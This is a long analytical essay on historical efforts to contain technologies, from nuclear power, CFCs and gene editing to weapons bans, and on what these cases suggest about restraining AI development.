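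Germany's nuclear phase-out succeeded completely as containment, but it was expensive. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data to predict what each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The published version puts the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. AI Impacts gives a figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year, but this may be too high because it matches the working paper, which gave a higher total cost of $12 billion. The method also assumes that wind and solar power would have grown as much without the phase-out. If Germany built more of them because it was closing reactors, the phase-out cost less than these estimates suggest.

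The economists conclude that Germany's nuclear phase-out made sense only to someone who greatly overestimated the danger of an accident. Yet more than 81 percent of Germans supported it in a 2015 survey. Some may have misjudged the risk, but others may have preferred steady harm from pollution to a small chance of having to abandon a region.

Germany had not reversed its nuclear phase-out by late 2026, though pressure to do so was growing. Former plant managers told the government in June that restarting reactors was feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). The broadcaster ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reports that experts in the economy ministry apparently doubted that small reactors were ready for the market. Spain had planned to follow Germany and close reactors that supplied about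 a fifth of its electricity. Parties that favour nuclear power won its general election in November 2026, though Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) notes that energy was not the deciding issue.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

The United States nearly stopped building nuclear reactors without ever banning nuclear power. American companies have completed only two reactors begun since 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. AI Impacts mostly blames regulators, who kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

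Regulation was not the only cause. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) also identifies a lack of standard designs, more expensive labour and materials, and technical complexity as causes. In France, the government wanted reactors and the anti-nuclear movement achieved little, but construction costs still at least doubled, partly because France replaced a proven American design with its own. In China, costs had halved by the early 2000s and have changed little since. China kept its rules stable, gave state-owned builders cheap loans and learned to make the parts at home.

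Products usually get cheaper as firms gain experience in making them. Economists measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total amount built doubles. For reactors, the formula is

C = C₀ · (x / x₀)^b

C is the construction cost per kilowatt once the world has built a total capacity of x. C₀ is the cost at some earlier capacity x₀, and b is negative if costs fall as capacity grows. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^b, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^b. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, fitted this formula to reactors in seven countries. Costs had been falling nearly everywhere, but they began to rise in the United States around 1967 and in most of the other countries soon afterwards:

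| Country | Change in cost per doubling, early period | Change in cost per doubling, later period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | −23% | +94% |
| Germany | Between −27% and −35% | +82% |
| South Korea | No reactors yet | −33% |
| All seven countries | −24% | −(−23%), a rise of 23% |

World nuclear capacity, counted by construction starts, doubled about four times between 1967 and 2015. At the early American rate, a 23 percent fall in the cost of a reactor with each doubling, that growth would have cut the cost to about 35 percent of its starting level (0.77⁴ ≈ 0.35). At the later rate, a 94 percent rise with each doubling, it multiplied the cost by about 14 (1.94⁴ ≈ 14).

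World capacity, safety rules and the size of plants all grew in the same years, and Lang did not try to separate their effects, so the later figures do not mean that builders got worse with practice. Construction starts worldwide did not peak until 1976, so a shortage of orders cannot have started the rise in costs, but it probably kept costs high afterwards. When utilities stopped ordering reactors, suppliers left the business and experienced builders retired, so the next plant cost more and attracted fewer buyers. The two Vogtle reactors cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. The second was much cheaper because builders had learned from the first, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

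Lang calculates that if the early trends had continued, nuclear power could have replaced enough coal and gas to prevent up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide. For that to happen, reactors would have had to become about 90 percent cheaper than they are now, which is hard to believe. He also assumes that coal kills 60 people per terawatt-hour, while AI Impacts uses 25. With AI Impacts' death rates for coal and gas, the same extra nuclear electricity would have prevented about 4 million deaths. Even this figure is best read as an upper limit on the harm done by restrictions, because restrictions caused only part of the rise in costs.

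Cheap gas has also reduced what Americans lose by not building reactors. AI Impacts estimates that at South Korean construction costs, nuclear power would cost the United States about as much as gas power. Generating a fifth of the country's electricity from nuclear power instead of coal would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year, but only about 2,000 if it replaced gas.

American policy now favours new reactors. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) approved the country's first small modular reactor after a 14-month review. In November it issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor. The government has also offered $17.5 billion in conditional loans towards equipment for up to ten large reactors, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews (2026). But *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (Young, 2026) reports that costs remain high and some projects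 are in trouble. The industry has also been too optimistic before. According to the Cato Institute, in the 2000s it promised reactors for $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, a price at which Vogtle's two reactors would have cost less than $5 billion.

### Solar geoengineering

No government has tried solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with tiny particles sprayed into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. In a companion case study, AI Impacts (2023) estimates that geoengineering would have a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and a worldwide benefit of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

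These figures overstate the temptation, because no single country would receive most of the benefit. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain roughly $10 billion a year on balance, a modest reward for a government that other countries might blame for any drought. The benefit is also very uncertain, because it depends on the particles preventing most of the damage from climate change without serious side effects. They could shift rainfall or harm the ozone layer, and temperatures would rise quickly if a war or political crisis interrupted the spraying.

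Scientists and campaigners have influenced research on solar geoengineering more than its deployment. Until 2006, researchers published only one or two papers a year on it, partly because many thought that discussing it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Then Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, argued for studying it, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

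Outdoor experiments remained much harder to carry out. British researchers planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high, but cancelled the test in 2012 after protests and a dispute over a patent application. In 2021 a Harvard team wanted to test a balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and the team called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024. AI Impacts argues that the lack of such experiments now keeps large countries from going further, because nobody knows how large the risks are.

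Private companies have been less cautious. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released small balloons of sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Mexico announced a ban after the company launched balloons there. Stardust Solutions, which is developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025. Some governments have also become more willing to fund research. In 2025 a British agency committed about £57 million to a programme that includes small outdoor experiments.

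In the United States, Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Some supporters of these laws were worried about "chemtrails", which conspiracy theorists claim aircraft secretly spray. The bans can stop launches within a state, but they can't keep out the cooling from launches elsewhere, because particles in the stratosphere spread around the world.

Restraint therefore explains why so few experiments have taken place. It less clearly explains why there is no full programme, since one would offer little profit to a company and only a modest gain to most countries.

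### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were profitable, and manufacturers used them widely in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were stable, non-flammable and not very toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica.

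In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit the production and use of CFCs. The treaty at first required rich countries to halve both by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to stop production almost completely by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every country in the United Nations has joined. World production fell from about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing.

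Many uses of CFCs had no good substitute when the negotiations began. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980 because they would cost more than CFCs and nobody would have a reason to buy them. It resumed the work once regulation looked likely. The treaty then created a market for substitutes, and the companies that lost CFC sales were well placed to supply it. Richer countries also paid much of poorer countries' cost of switching, and governments allowed exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers until replacements were ready.

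The phase-out of CFCs restricted a useful product, but people could keep using refrigerators, unlike when a technology is shut down and nothing replaces what it does. Some of the first substitutes still damaged ozone, and others turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which countries agreed in 2016 to reduce.

Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted. The phase-out has otherwise held, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

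### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried they might create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments until they understood the risks better.

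The moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments was a clear case of restraint, since scientists could do the experiments and badly wanted to. It had no legal force, but nobody is known to have broken it. It was also short, because in February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would still have to wait.

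The American government turned the Asilomar proposals into official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. Researchers made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982. The restrictions therefore mainly delayed some experiments by a year or two. Scientists paused the work in order to continue it more safely, so Asilomar does not prove, as people sometimes claim, that scientists can give up a dangerous technology. Genetic engineering is now routine in medicine and industry.

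### Human cloning and edited children

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned the use of cloning to produce a human baby, though the United States has no federal law against it. A few people have claimed to have cloned a baby, but none has provided evidence.

Cloning a person would be dangerous, and few people have much reason to want it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2018 implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy births. Most infertile couples can have children in other ways. Bans and moral disapproval surely matter too, since companies openly sell cloned dogs for about $50,000 even though most cloning attempts fail. But bans on human cloning have faced little pressure, so they are weak evidence of how well such bans would hold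 against strong demand.

Heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo and of any descendants, is a harder test of containment. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the following year. His work broke Chinese guidelines, and other scientists almost universally condemned it, partly because there were safer ways to protect the children from HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a crime.

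About 75 countries prohibit heritable human genome editing, and the United States has blocked clinical trials since 2015 by barring its drug regulator from considering them. Many scientists also called for a moratorium in 2019. The restrictions did not stop He Jiankui, who announced the birth of edited children in 2018, but they seem to have discouraged others. Nobody else publicly reported the birth of an edited child in the seven years after his announcement.

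Part of the reason is technical. Editing can miss some of an embryo's cells or change DNA in the wrong place. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can also avoid passing it on by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one, so few need editing. Waiting therefore probably does little harm for now, though it would do more if editing became safe enough to prevent common diseases.

By the end of 2025, at least three American companies, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards editing human embryos. Preventive had raised about $30 million from investors and said it would not try to produce a baby unless its research showed that editing was safe. In May 2025, three scientific and industry groups called for a ten-year moratorium. If the companies solve the safety problem, commercial pressure against the restriction on embryo editing will be much stronger than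 it has been so far.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that natural predators might be unable to digest it. If it escaped, it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

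"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", published in Science in 2024, called on researchers not to create mirror organisms, and on funders not to support such work, unless convincing evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. At least one co-author, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. The call has no legal force, and it doesn't cover individual mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

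Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, and the scientists thought doing so would take at least a decade. Restraint therefore requires little sacrifice, since no company has a product to lose and chemists can already make small mirror molecules without living cells. The agreement remains mostly untested because researchers have so far given up a distant goal, which is much easier than giving up something that works.

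### Challenge trials and the cost of caution

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect a small number of volunteers to learn whether a vaccine works. This is much faster than an ordinary trial, in which they vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some of them to catch the disease. Tens of thousands of people volunteered for challenge trials in 2020, but no COVID-19 vaccine developer used one before the first vaccines were approved. Regulators and ethicists worried about infecting people with a new disease that had no reliable treatment.

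AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that doing without challenge trials led to $1 trillion to $10 trillion in losses and 100,000 to 1 million deaths. It attributes the absence of these trials to people's biased judgment of ethics boards, which they blame if a volunteer dies but not if others die waiting for a vaccine.

The higher figures are hard to justify. The main trials of the leading vaccines began in late July 2020, and Britain approved the first one in early December, so challenge trials could have brought approval forward by a few months at most. Researchers would first have needed time to prepare a suitable dose of the virus. Regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people, and factories could not have made enough doses for everyone by the autumn. But more than a million people with confirmed COVID-19 died worldwide in the last five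 months of 2020, so even limited earlier vaccination could have saved many lives.

Later evidence suggests that the danger to volunteers was small. British researchers began infecting 36 healthy young adults in March 2021, and none became seriously ill. That trial was too small to detect a small risk of death, but *Assessing the risks of current COVID-19 challenge trials systematically* also concludes that the risks were clearly acceptable for those eligible. The decision in 2020, however, had to rest on much weaker evidence about who could be infected safely.

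## How often has containment worked?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often people have contained a technology. Several people have collected cases, and the best-known collections support opposite conclusions. The writer Kevin Kelly counted bans and concluded that technologies "can be postponed but not stopped". Matthijs Maas collected delayed and abandoned projects and found more restraint than people usually expect. They disagree mainly because they looked for different things and judged success differently. Both probably missed many cases.

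### What the surveys looked for

For *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the last 1,000 years. He counted official orders against a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture. He found about 40, and his plot of their durations by starting year showed that later bans were shorter. Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010) repeats the count and adds that he left out technologies that people merely ignored. The only worldwide retreat he thought was working was the reduction in nuclear stockpiles.

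Kelly measured how long bans stayed in force, not whether they worked while they lasted, which he admits is "a much harder question." He also acknowledges that bans meant to protect a trade can achieve their goals for a time.

Maas studied technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, whether or not a law required it. In Verfassungsblog, he defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. His examples include a Soviet computer network that a committee cancelled and American attempts to control the weather during the Vietnam War. In online comments, he says he has about 160 candidate cases. He rated each for how strong the restraint was and how well it might apply to advanced AI, but he calls the ratings subjective and says many cases need much more work. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect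 but better than rational self-interest would predict, and better than people at the time often expected. This conclusion compares the record with expectations and does not measure how often restraint succeeds.

The research group AI Impacts used a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. This excludes projects that sponsors dropped because of cost. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related work. By October 2023, they had investigated only three: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials. They listed eleven more as plausible, including airships, fracking and nuclear explosions for construction.

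Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, asked a narrower question, whether protest has ever stopped a technology. Harrison looked for technologies with commercial or strategic backing similar to AI's, whose opponents had similar worries, and where protest might have made a difference. For each outcome, Harrison estimated how much more likely protest had made it:

| Outcome | Increase in likelihood, in percentage points |
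| --- | --- |
| Tighter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of Harvard's geoengineering test | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

Harrison discloses that these estimates are personal judgements based on two to four hours of research per case, and also discloses having taken part in protests against AI. The estimates for Kazakhstan are low because American money and diplomacy also mattered, although protesters forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. The survey gives good reason to think that protest has sometimes helped stop a technology. But it cannot show how often, because Harrison chose cases where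 protest might have mattered and so left out most of the protests that achieved nothing.

### Are bans getting shorter?

Kelly's chart includes only bans that have ended. It therefore leaves out bans that were still in force when he first published it, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons and the ban on blinding lasers.

Leaving out unfinished bans also makes recent bans look shorter than they are. A ban that began in 1500 could have lasted 506 years by 2006, but one that began in 1950 could have lasted only 56. Suppose that in every period half of all bans last 10 years and the other half last 100. All the bans that began in 1800 would have ended by 2006, with an average length of 55 years. Of those that began in 1950, only the ten-year bans would have ended. The chart would show the average falling from 55 years to 10, even though the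 true average had stayed at 55.

Kelly's explanation is that bans now go out of date faster because the products they cover do. This may be true, but the chart is poor evidence for it.

Some of Kelly's dates are also doubtful. He says in his blog post that Japan outlawed guns for a century and in his book that it did so for three centuries, while Maas says 250 years, but Japanese villagers legally owned guns for much of that time. Kelly writes that Ming China outlawed exploration ships for three centuries, but the dynasty lasted only 276 years and legalised most private overseas trade 196 years after banning it. His book also repeats the doubtful claim that scribes delayed printing in Paris by 20 years. Kelly says only a handful of bans lasted several hundred years, so mistakes about two of the longest could change the trend considerably.

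*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger, draws a more hopeful conclusion from cases that are mostly still ongoing. It reports that most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. But several of its main examples, such as the near-halt in American reactor building and the ban on biological weapons, began in the 1970s and had not ended when he wrote. Fifty years is therefore roughly how long anyone has been able to observe them, and they could end soon or last much longer.

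### What counts as a case, and as a success?

Kelly thinks 40 prohibitions in 1,000 years is remarkably few. The figure is probably an undercount, at least if each ban counts separately. European governments banned the ribbon loom or some use of printed cotton at least six times between 1664 and 1721. If Kelly counted each technology once, those six bans would count as two. His post names only about a dozen of the banned technologies and gives durations for three, so readers cannot tell which method he used.

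The same problem affects nuclear weapons. A survey could count the effort to limit their spread as one case, a partial success. Or it could count each country as a case, in which case 22 of the 31 countries that explored the bomb, or 71 percent, are successes. Adding those 31 cases to Kelly's 40 would produce a much higher success rate than adding one, although the history would be the same.

People also disagree about what success means. Kelly counts France's 73-year ban on printed cotton as another failure, because he sees it as a postponement. Under Maas's approach, it could count as a long delay caused by government policy. AI Impacts would leave it out because the government was protecting other producers rather than giving up a technology it wanted.

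Japan's gun controls show the same disagreement. Maas counts them among his cases of remarkable delay, while Kelly treats them as one of the rare long bans that still ended. A delay of either 100 or 250 years would have been more than enough for a government that wanted 50 years to prepare for a technology, but would not have satisfied one that wanted the technology never to exist.

Some claims that sound opposed are therefore compatible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to ban superintelligent AI. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity is "pretty good at regulating and slowing down" technology. Kelly could accept that, since he says only that nobody can stop a technology for good. The supplement's examples are also very broad, and include the exams that every American state requires of hairdressers,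 which restrict who may do a job but do not keep any technology from spreading.

The surveys are also not independent. Nuclear weapons appear in all four, and Harrison thanks Maas for comments. The similar conclusions from Maas, AI Impacts and Harrison are therefore weaker support than if each had searched separate records.

### Forgotten projects and hopeless ones

Maas thinks his list may be too short, because people easily forget technologies that nobody built. A cancelled project may leave only a file in an archive, without the laws, prosecutions and complaints that a ban leaves.

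Maas's critics can reply that his list of abandoned technologies is too long, because some of them would have failed anyway. The list includes an American military plan from the early 1960s to bounce radio signals off hundreds of millions of copper needles in orbit. The Americans did launch the needles, in 1963, and lost interest mainly because communications satellites did the job better. Maas also suggests that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Perhaps some did, but the electric cars' short range would also have hurt sales.

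Writers can disagree about which cases count as containment. Thierry (2026), in a social media thread arguing that AI is not inevitable, includes Congress's 1971 decision to stop funding an American supersonic airliner. Harrison excluded that case, partly because technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more than protest. Thierry's next example, the 1973 US ban on supersonic flight over land because of the noise, is stronger. The ban has held for 53 years, though the government is now easing it for quieter aircraft.

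An invented example shows how much forgotten and unworkable projects could affect the results. Suppose people have tried to contain 60 technologies, and an attempt succeeds if they dropped the technology before anyone used it or if a ban on it lasted. They dropped 30 before use, but historians remember only six of these. Governments banned the other 30 when they were already in use. Three of those bans lasted, and historians remember all 30.

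| Cases counted | Successes | Total | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only those that historians remember | 6 + 3 = 9 | 36 | 25% |
| All of them | 30 + 3 = 33 | 60 | 55% |
| All except 20 dropped technologies that would never have worked | 10 + 3 = 13 | 40 | About 33% |

Forgetting the dropped projects makes containment look less than half as successful as it was, as Maas suspects. Excluding projects that could not have worked removes most of that difference. The third row is the most useful measure, because nobody needs to restrain a technology that cannot work. But to calculate it, a researcher would have to find the forgotten projects and judge whether each would have worked, which is often impossible for something nobody built.

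All three rows also leave out people who tried to stop a technology before anyone used it and failed. In 1949, for example, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to develop the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead within months. Adding 25 such failures to the invented example would lower the success rate to 13 in 65, or 20 percent. A reader commenting on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* made a similar objection to Heninger's list, which includes many technologies that people stopped but few that they tried and failed to stop.

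AI Impacts tries to exclude unworkable technologies by asking whether someone gave up a large gain, but it is often unclear who would have received that gain. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the main reason to doubt that its three cases show strong resistance to temptation. For instance, earlier vaccines could have saved many lives, but Pfizer would not necessarily have earned more by selling them two months sooner. The temptation in these cases may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

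### Is there a base rate?

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the share of all attempts that succeed, before considering what is special about a new case. The surveys do not provide a base rate for containment. They do not even show whether it is closer to 10 percent or 50 percent, since the rate in the invented example ranges from 20 to 55 percent depending on which cases are counted.

Only a small share of useful technologies have ever been contained, because people seldom try to ban one, as Kelly and Heninger agree. That share is therefore a poor measure of how serious attempts turn out. Some restrictions have held for decades, which refutes the claim that containment never works, but very few have removed a useful technology from the whole world for good.

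The nuclear figure of 22 in 31 is more reliable than any overall rate because it counts every country that considered the bomb, whatever it decided. It also does not depend much on the exact count. Maas gives a range of 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered. If there were 38 and only nine countries had weapons today, the share without them would be 76 percent instead of 71 percent. But the bomb is a very unusual weapon, and there is no good reason to apply its rate to looms or gene editing.

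Suleyman and Harrison disagree about which technologies to compare with AI. Suleyman relies mostly on general-purpose technologies such as printing and electricity, which have uses across most of the economy. Harrison replies that these are a poor guide to restraining AI, because individual inventors developed many of them without the large companies and rival states that now back AI. The objection is fair, but choosing technologies by their similarity to AI leaves only a few cases, and people will disagree about which similarities matter.

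### What a better dataset would need

A better survey would choose its cases before knowing how they turned out, so that it included both failures and successes. For example, researchers could take every bill, petition and draft treaty that proposed to restrict a technology in one country over 50 years, and find out what happened to each. For technologies dropped before use, they could follow every project on a military agency's old funding lists.

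It would also need written rules for including a case. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of abandoned AI systems, is a useful model. Its researchers searched a public database of AI incidents for responses containing words such as "suspension", "scrapped" or "withdrawal". They excluded systems that developers had only updated or later brought back, and recorded when and why developers abandoned each of the others. Other researchers can repeat these steps and check the results. An incident database will miss projects that companies dropped quietly, but the researchers also surveyed people who work on AI, which could reveal some of those projects.

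For each case, the dataset should record exactly what the restriction covered and whether people obeyed it. Iglesias Keller and Appelman note in *An anatomy of digital technology bans* that bans on digital technologies are rarely complete prohibitions. A May 2026 brief from the Becker Friedman Institute reports that only about one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 complied with the country's social media ban. If Kelly's chart included bans still in force, it would treat a ban like that the same way as one that everybody followed.

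Bans still in force should be recorded as lasting "at least" so many years. Statisticians routinely treat unfinished cases this way when they estimate how long patients survive, and it would correct the main fault in Kelly's chart. The delay would be the hardest entry to estimate, because it depends on when people would have adopted the technology without the restriction. Two researchers could estimate that date separately and publish both figures, which would at least show where the answer depends on judgement.

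## What separates the cases that worked from those that failed?

Nobody can say how often containment works, but comparing similar cases that turned out differently can suggest why it sometimes does. Economic historians, arms-control scholars and AI Impacts have each proposed explanations, but each started from a different kind of technology. Their explanations therefore need testing on pairs of cases, including some from outside their own fields.

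### Who loses, and whose side the government takes

A new machine usually leaves some people worse off. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (1992), Joel Mokyr argues that whether they can stop it depends on how much they stand to lose, how easily they can organise compared with the people who would gain, and which side the authorities take.

British handloom weavers rioted in the 1820s but failed to slow the power loom, while farm labourers held back threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830. Both groups had a lot to lose. The authorities' attitude explains the difference better than ease of organising does. Some magistrates urged farmers to give up their machines, and the labourers lived in villages across 45 counties, which made organising harder. It was probably also cheaper for a farmer to go back to hand threshing than for a mill owner to shut down his looms.

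Mokyr's other pair comes from printing. He says scribes could not hold back the press for long because society gained so much from it and the scribes could find work as clerks. The printers' guilds that came later were much stronger. In 1772 the master printers of Basel legally stopped Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts, and Mokyr blames such guilds for keeping press design unchanged until the Industrial Revolution. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because there is little evidence that scribes delayed the press at all, and better presses may also have had to wait for cheaper iron.

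Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, explains why workers resisted new machines more often than owners did. A mill owner with an outdated water wheel could buy a steam engine, but a middle-aged shearman could not buy a new skill. Although his children could learn one, this did not make up for his own loss.

### Rulers who fear losing power

Mokyr attributes Britain's early industrial lead partly to a government that consistently sided with innovators. Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that a ruler may block a technology that would make the country richer and increase his tax revenue, because it can also upset the political order and make him easier to remove. If he loses power, he cannot count on his successors to compensate him.

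In their model, a new technology multiplies output by α. Citizens remove the ruler if they expect to be better off without him, after allowing for the cost of the upheaval. That cost varies randomly around an average of μ if he has adopted the technology and γμ if he has blocked it. So μ measures how hard he is to remove, and γ (at least 1) measures how much of that protection the technology destroys. A new ruler would always adopt the technology, which gives citizens an extra reason to remove one who blocks it. His chances of losing power, which cannot go below 0 or above 1, are

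if he adopts: 1/2 − μ

if he blocks: 1/2 − γμ + (α − 1)

Suppose that the technology raises output by 10 percent (α = 1.1) and halves the ruler's protection (γ = 2):

| Ruler's position | Chance of removal if he adopts | Chance of removal if he blocks | Ruler's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong competition for power (μ = 0.05) | 45% | 50% | Adopt |
| In control but vulnerable (μ = 0.3) | 20% | 0% | Block |
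| Secure (μ = 0.6) | 0% | 0% | Adopt, for the extra revenue |

Only the ruler in the middle row blocks the technology. The example leaves out the value of extra revenue to a vulnerable ruler, which would make him slightly more willing to adopt it.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this theory to explain why Britain and Germany industrialised before Russia and Austria-Hungary. The landed aristocracies of Britain and Germany felt secure, while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared that railways would spread revolution. Russia's rulers changed course after defeat in the Crimean War made them more afraid of foreign armies than of their own subjects. The theory also fits Japan, where lords fighting each other for power adopted guns quickly. The Tokugawa shoguns then restricted guns, and rearming later helped to bring the shogunate down.

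It is hard to tell which rulers were secure without looking at what they did. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves note that the revolutions of 1848 hit Germany as hard as Austria-Hungary, which makes it difficult to call one aristocracy secure and the other vulnerable.

### Competition from outside

Desmet, Greif and Parente (2017) argue in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* that industrialisation depended less on the size of a market than on how strongly the guilds of different cities competed with each other. A guild could block a machine and keep its customers only if it had no nearby competitor. According to VoxEU, for example, the French town of Lille relaxed its guild's training rules in the late seventeenth century because its textile makers faced competition from rural Flemish weavers, who had no guild.

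Restrictions on a technology seem harder to sustain when rivals beyond their reach can use it. Neighbouring states undercut the ribbon loom bans, while no foreign rival tested Japan's gun controls for two centuries. Resistance to gig mills in England also fits this pattern, since Mokyr writes that the cloth industry declined in the western counties where workers resisted most effectively.

However, a country that refuses a technology does not always lose out to rivals that keep it. Rivals matter most when they can take over a trade or win a war. When Germany closed its nuclear reactors, France kept its own, which made the German exit easier because Germany could import electricity. The exit was expensive, but the people who paid for it could not easily get the decision made elsewhere.

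### When states can agree to limit a weapon

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that limits on weapons depend on whether states want them and can keep to them. States want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, though usefulness matters most. They can keep to it if the rule is clear, armies can follow it in practice, each side can see what the others are doing, and few states need to agree.

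Nuclear and chemical weapons show how much usefulness matters. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but the states that have them consider them decisive and have kept them. Gas is somewhat useful because even the threat of it makes soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and vision. But for most states, this advantage was not worth the suffering and the risk of retaliation.

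It is easy to call a weapon useless after states have given it up. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, but only the United States decided it could do without biological ones. A fair test of whether states give up weapons because they are useless would need evidence, such as budgets or war plans, of how much each government valued a weapon before it agreed to a limit.

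Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans usually work better than rules about when an army may use a weapon. Early in the twentieth century, states tried to limit which targets submarines and bombers could attack, and these limits collapsed in wartime. The bans on gas and blinding lasers did better. But this may be because states are more willing to ban a weapon completely if they can do without it. That makes it hard to accept Scharre and Lamberth's suggestion that complete bans on military aircraft or submarines might have succeeded.

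The evidence on visibility is stronger. Neither the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited large warships, nor the Biological Weapons Convention provided for inspectors. Rival navies could see large ships under construction, and the naval limits mostly held until Japan left the system in 1936. The Soviet Union, however, could easily hide its germ programme.

An agreement among fewer parties is easier to reach but can be more fragile. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on very complicated missile limits because only two governments had to accept them. Nothing remained of those limits after Russia and the United States fell out, whereas the landmine convention is still in force after five members left.

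Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. Since 1985, governments have coordinated controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons through the Australia Group, without a binding treaty. Warring countries broke binding rules in both world wars.

### Norms, accidents and cautious regulators

AI Impacts drew its lessons from nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials, and warns that some are speculative. One lesson is that social norms are especially strong when they support a regulation. A drug company that infected volunteers without regulators' permission in 2020 would have risked a fine, but also its standing with doctors and possibly its survival.

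Another explanation is that scientists have the most influence early, while a field is small enough for a few respected people to steer it. Recombinant DNA fits this well, since nobody is known to have broken the 1974 moratorium. Gene editing of embryos fits less well, because He Jiankui went ahead despite a strong norm among scientists. By 2018 many more laboratories had the necessary tools, and it took only one person willing to ignore the norm to break it. The 1974 pause also required much less patience, since it lasted only months.

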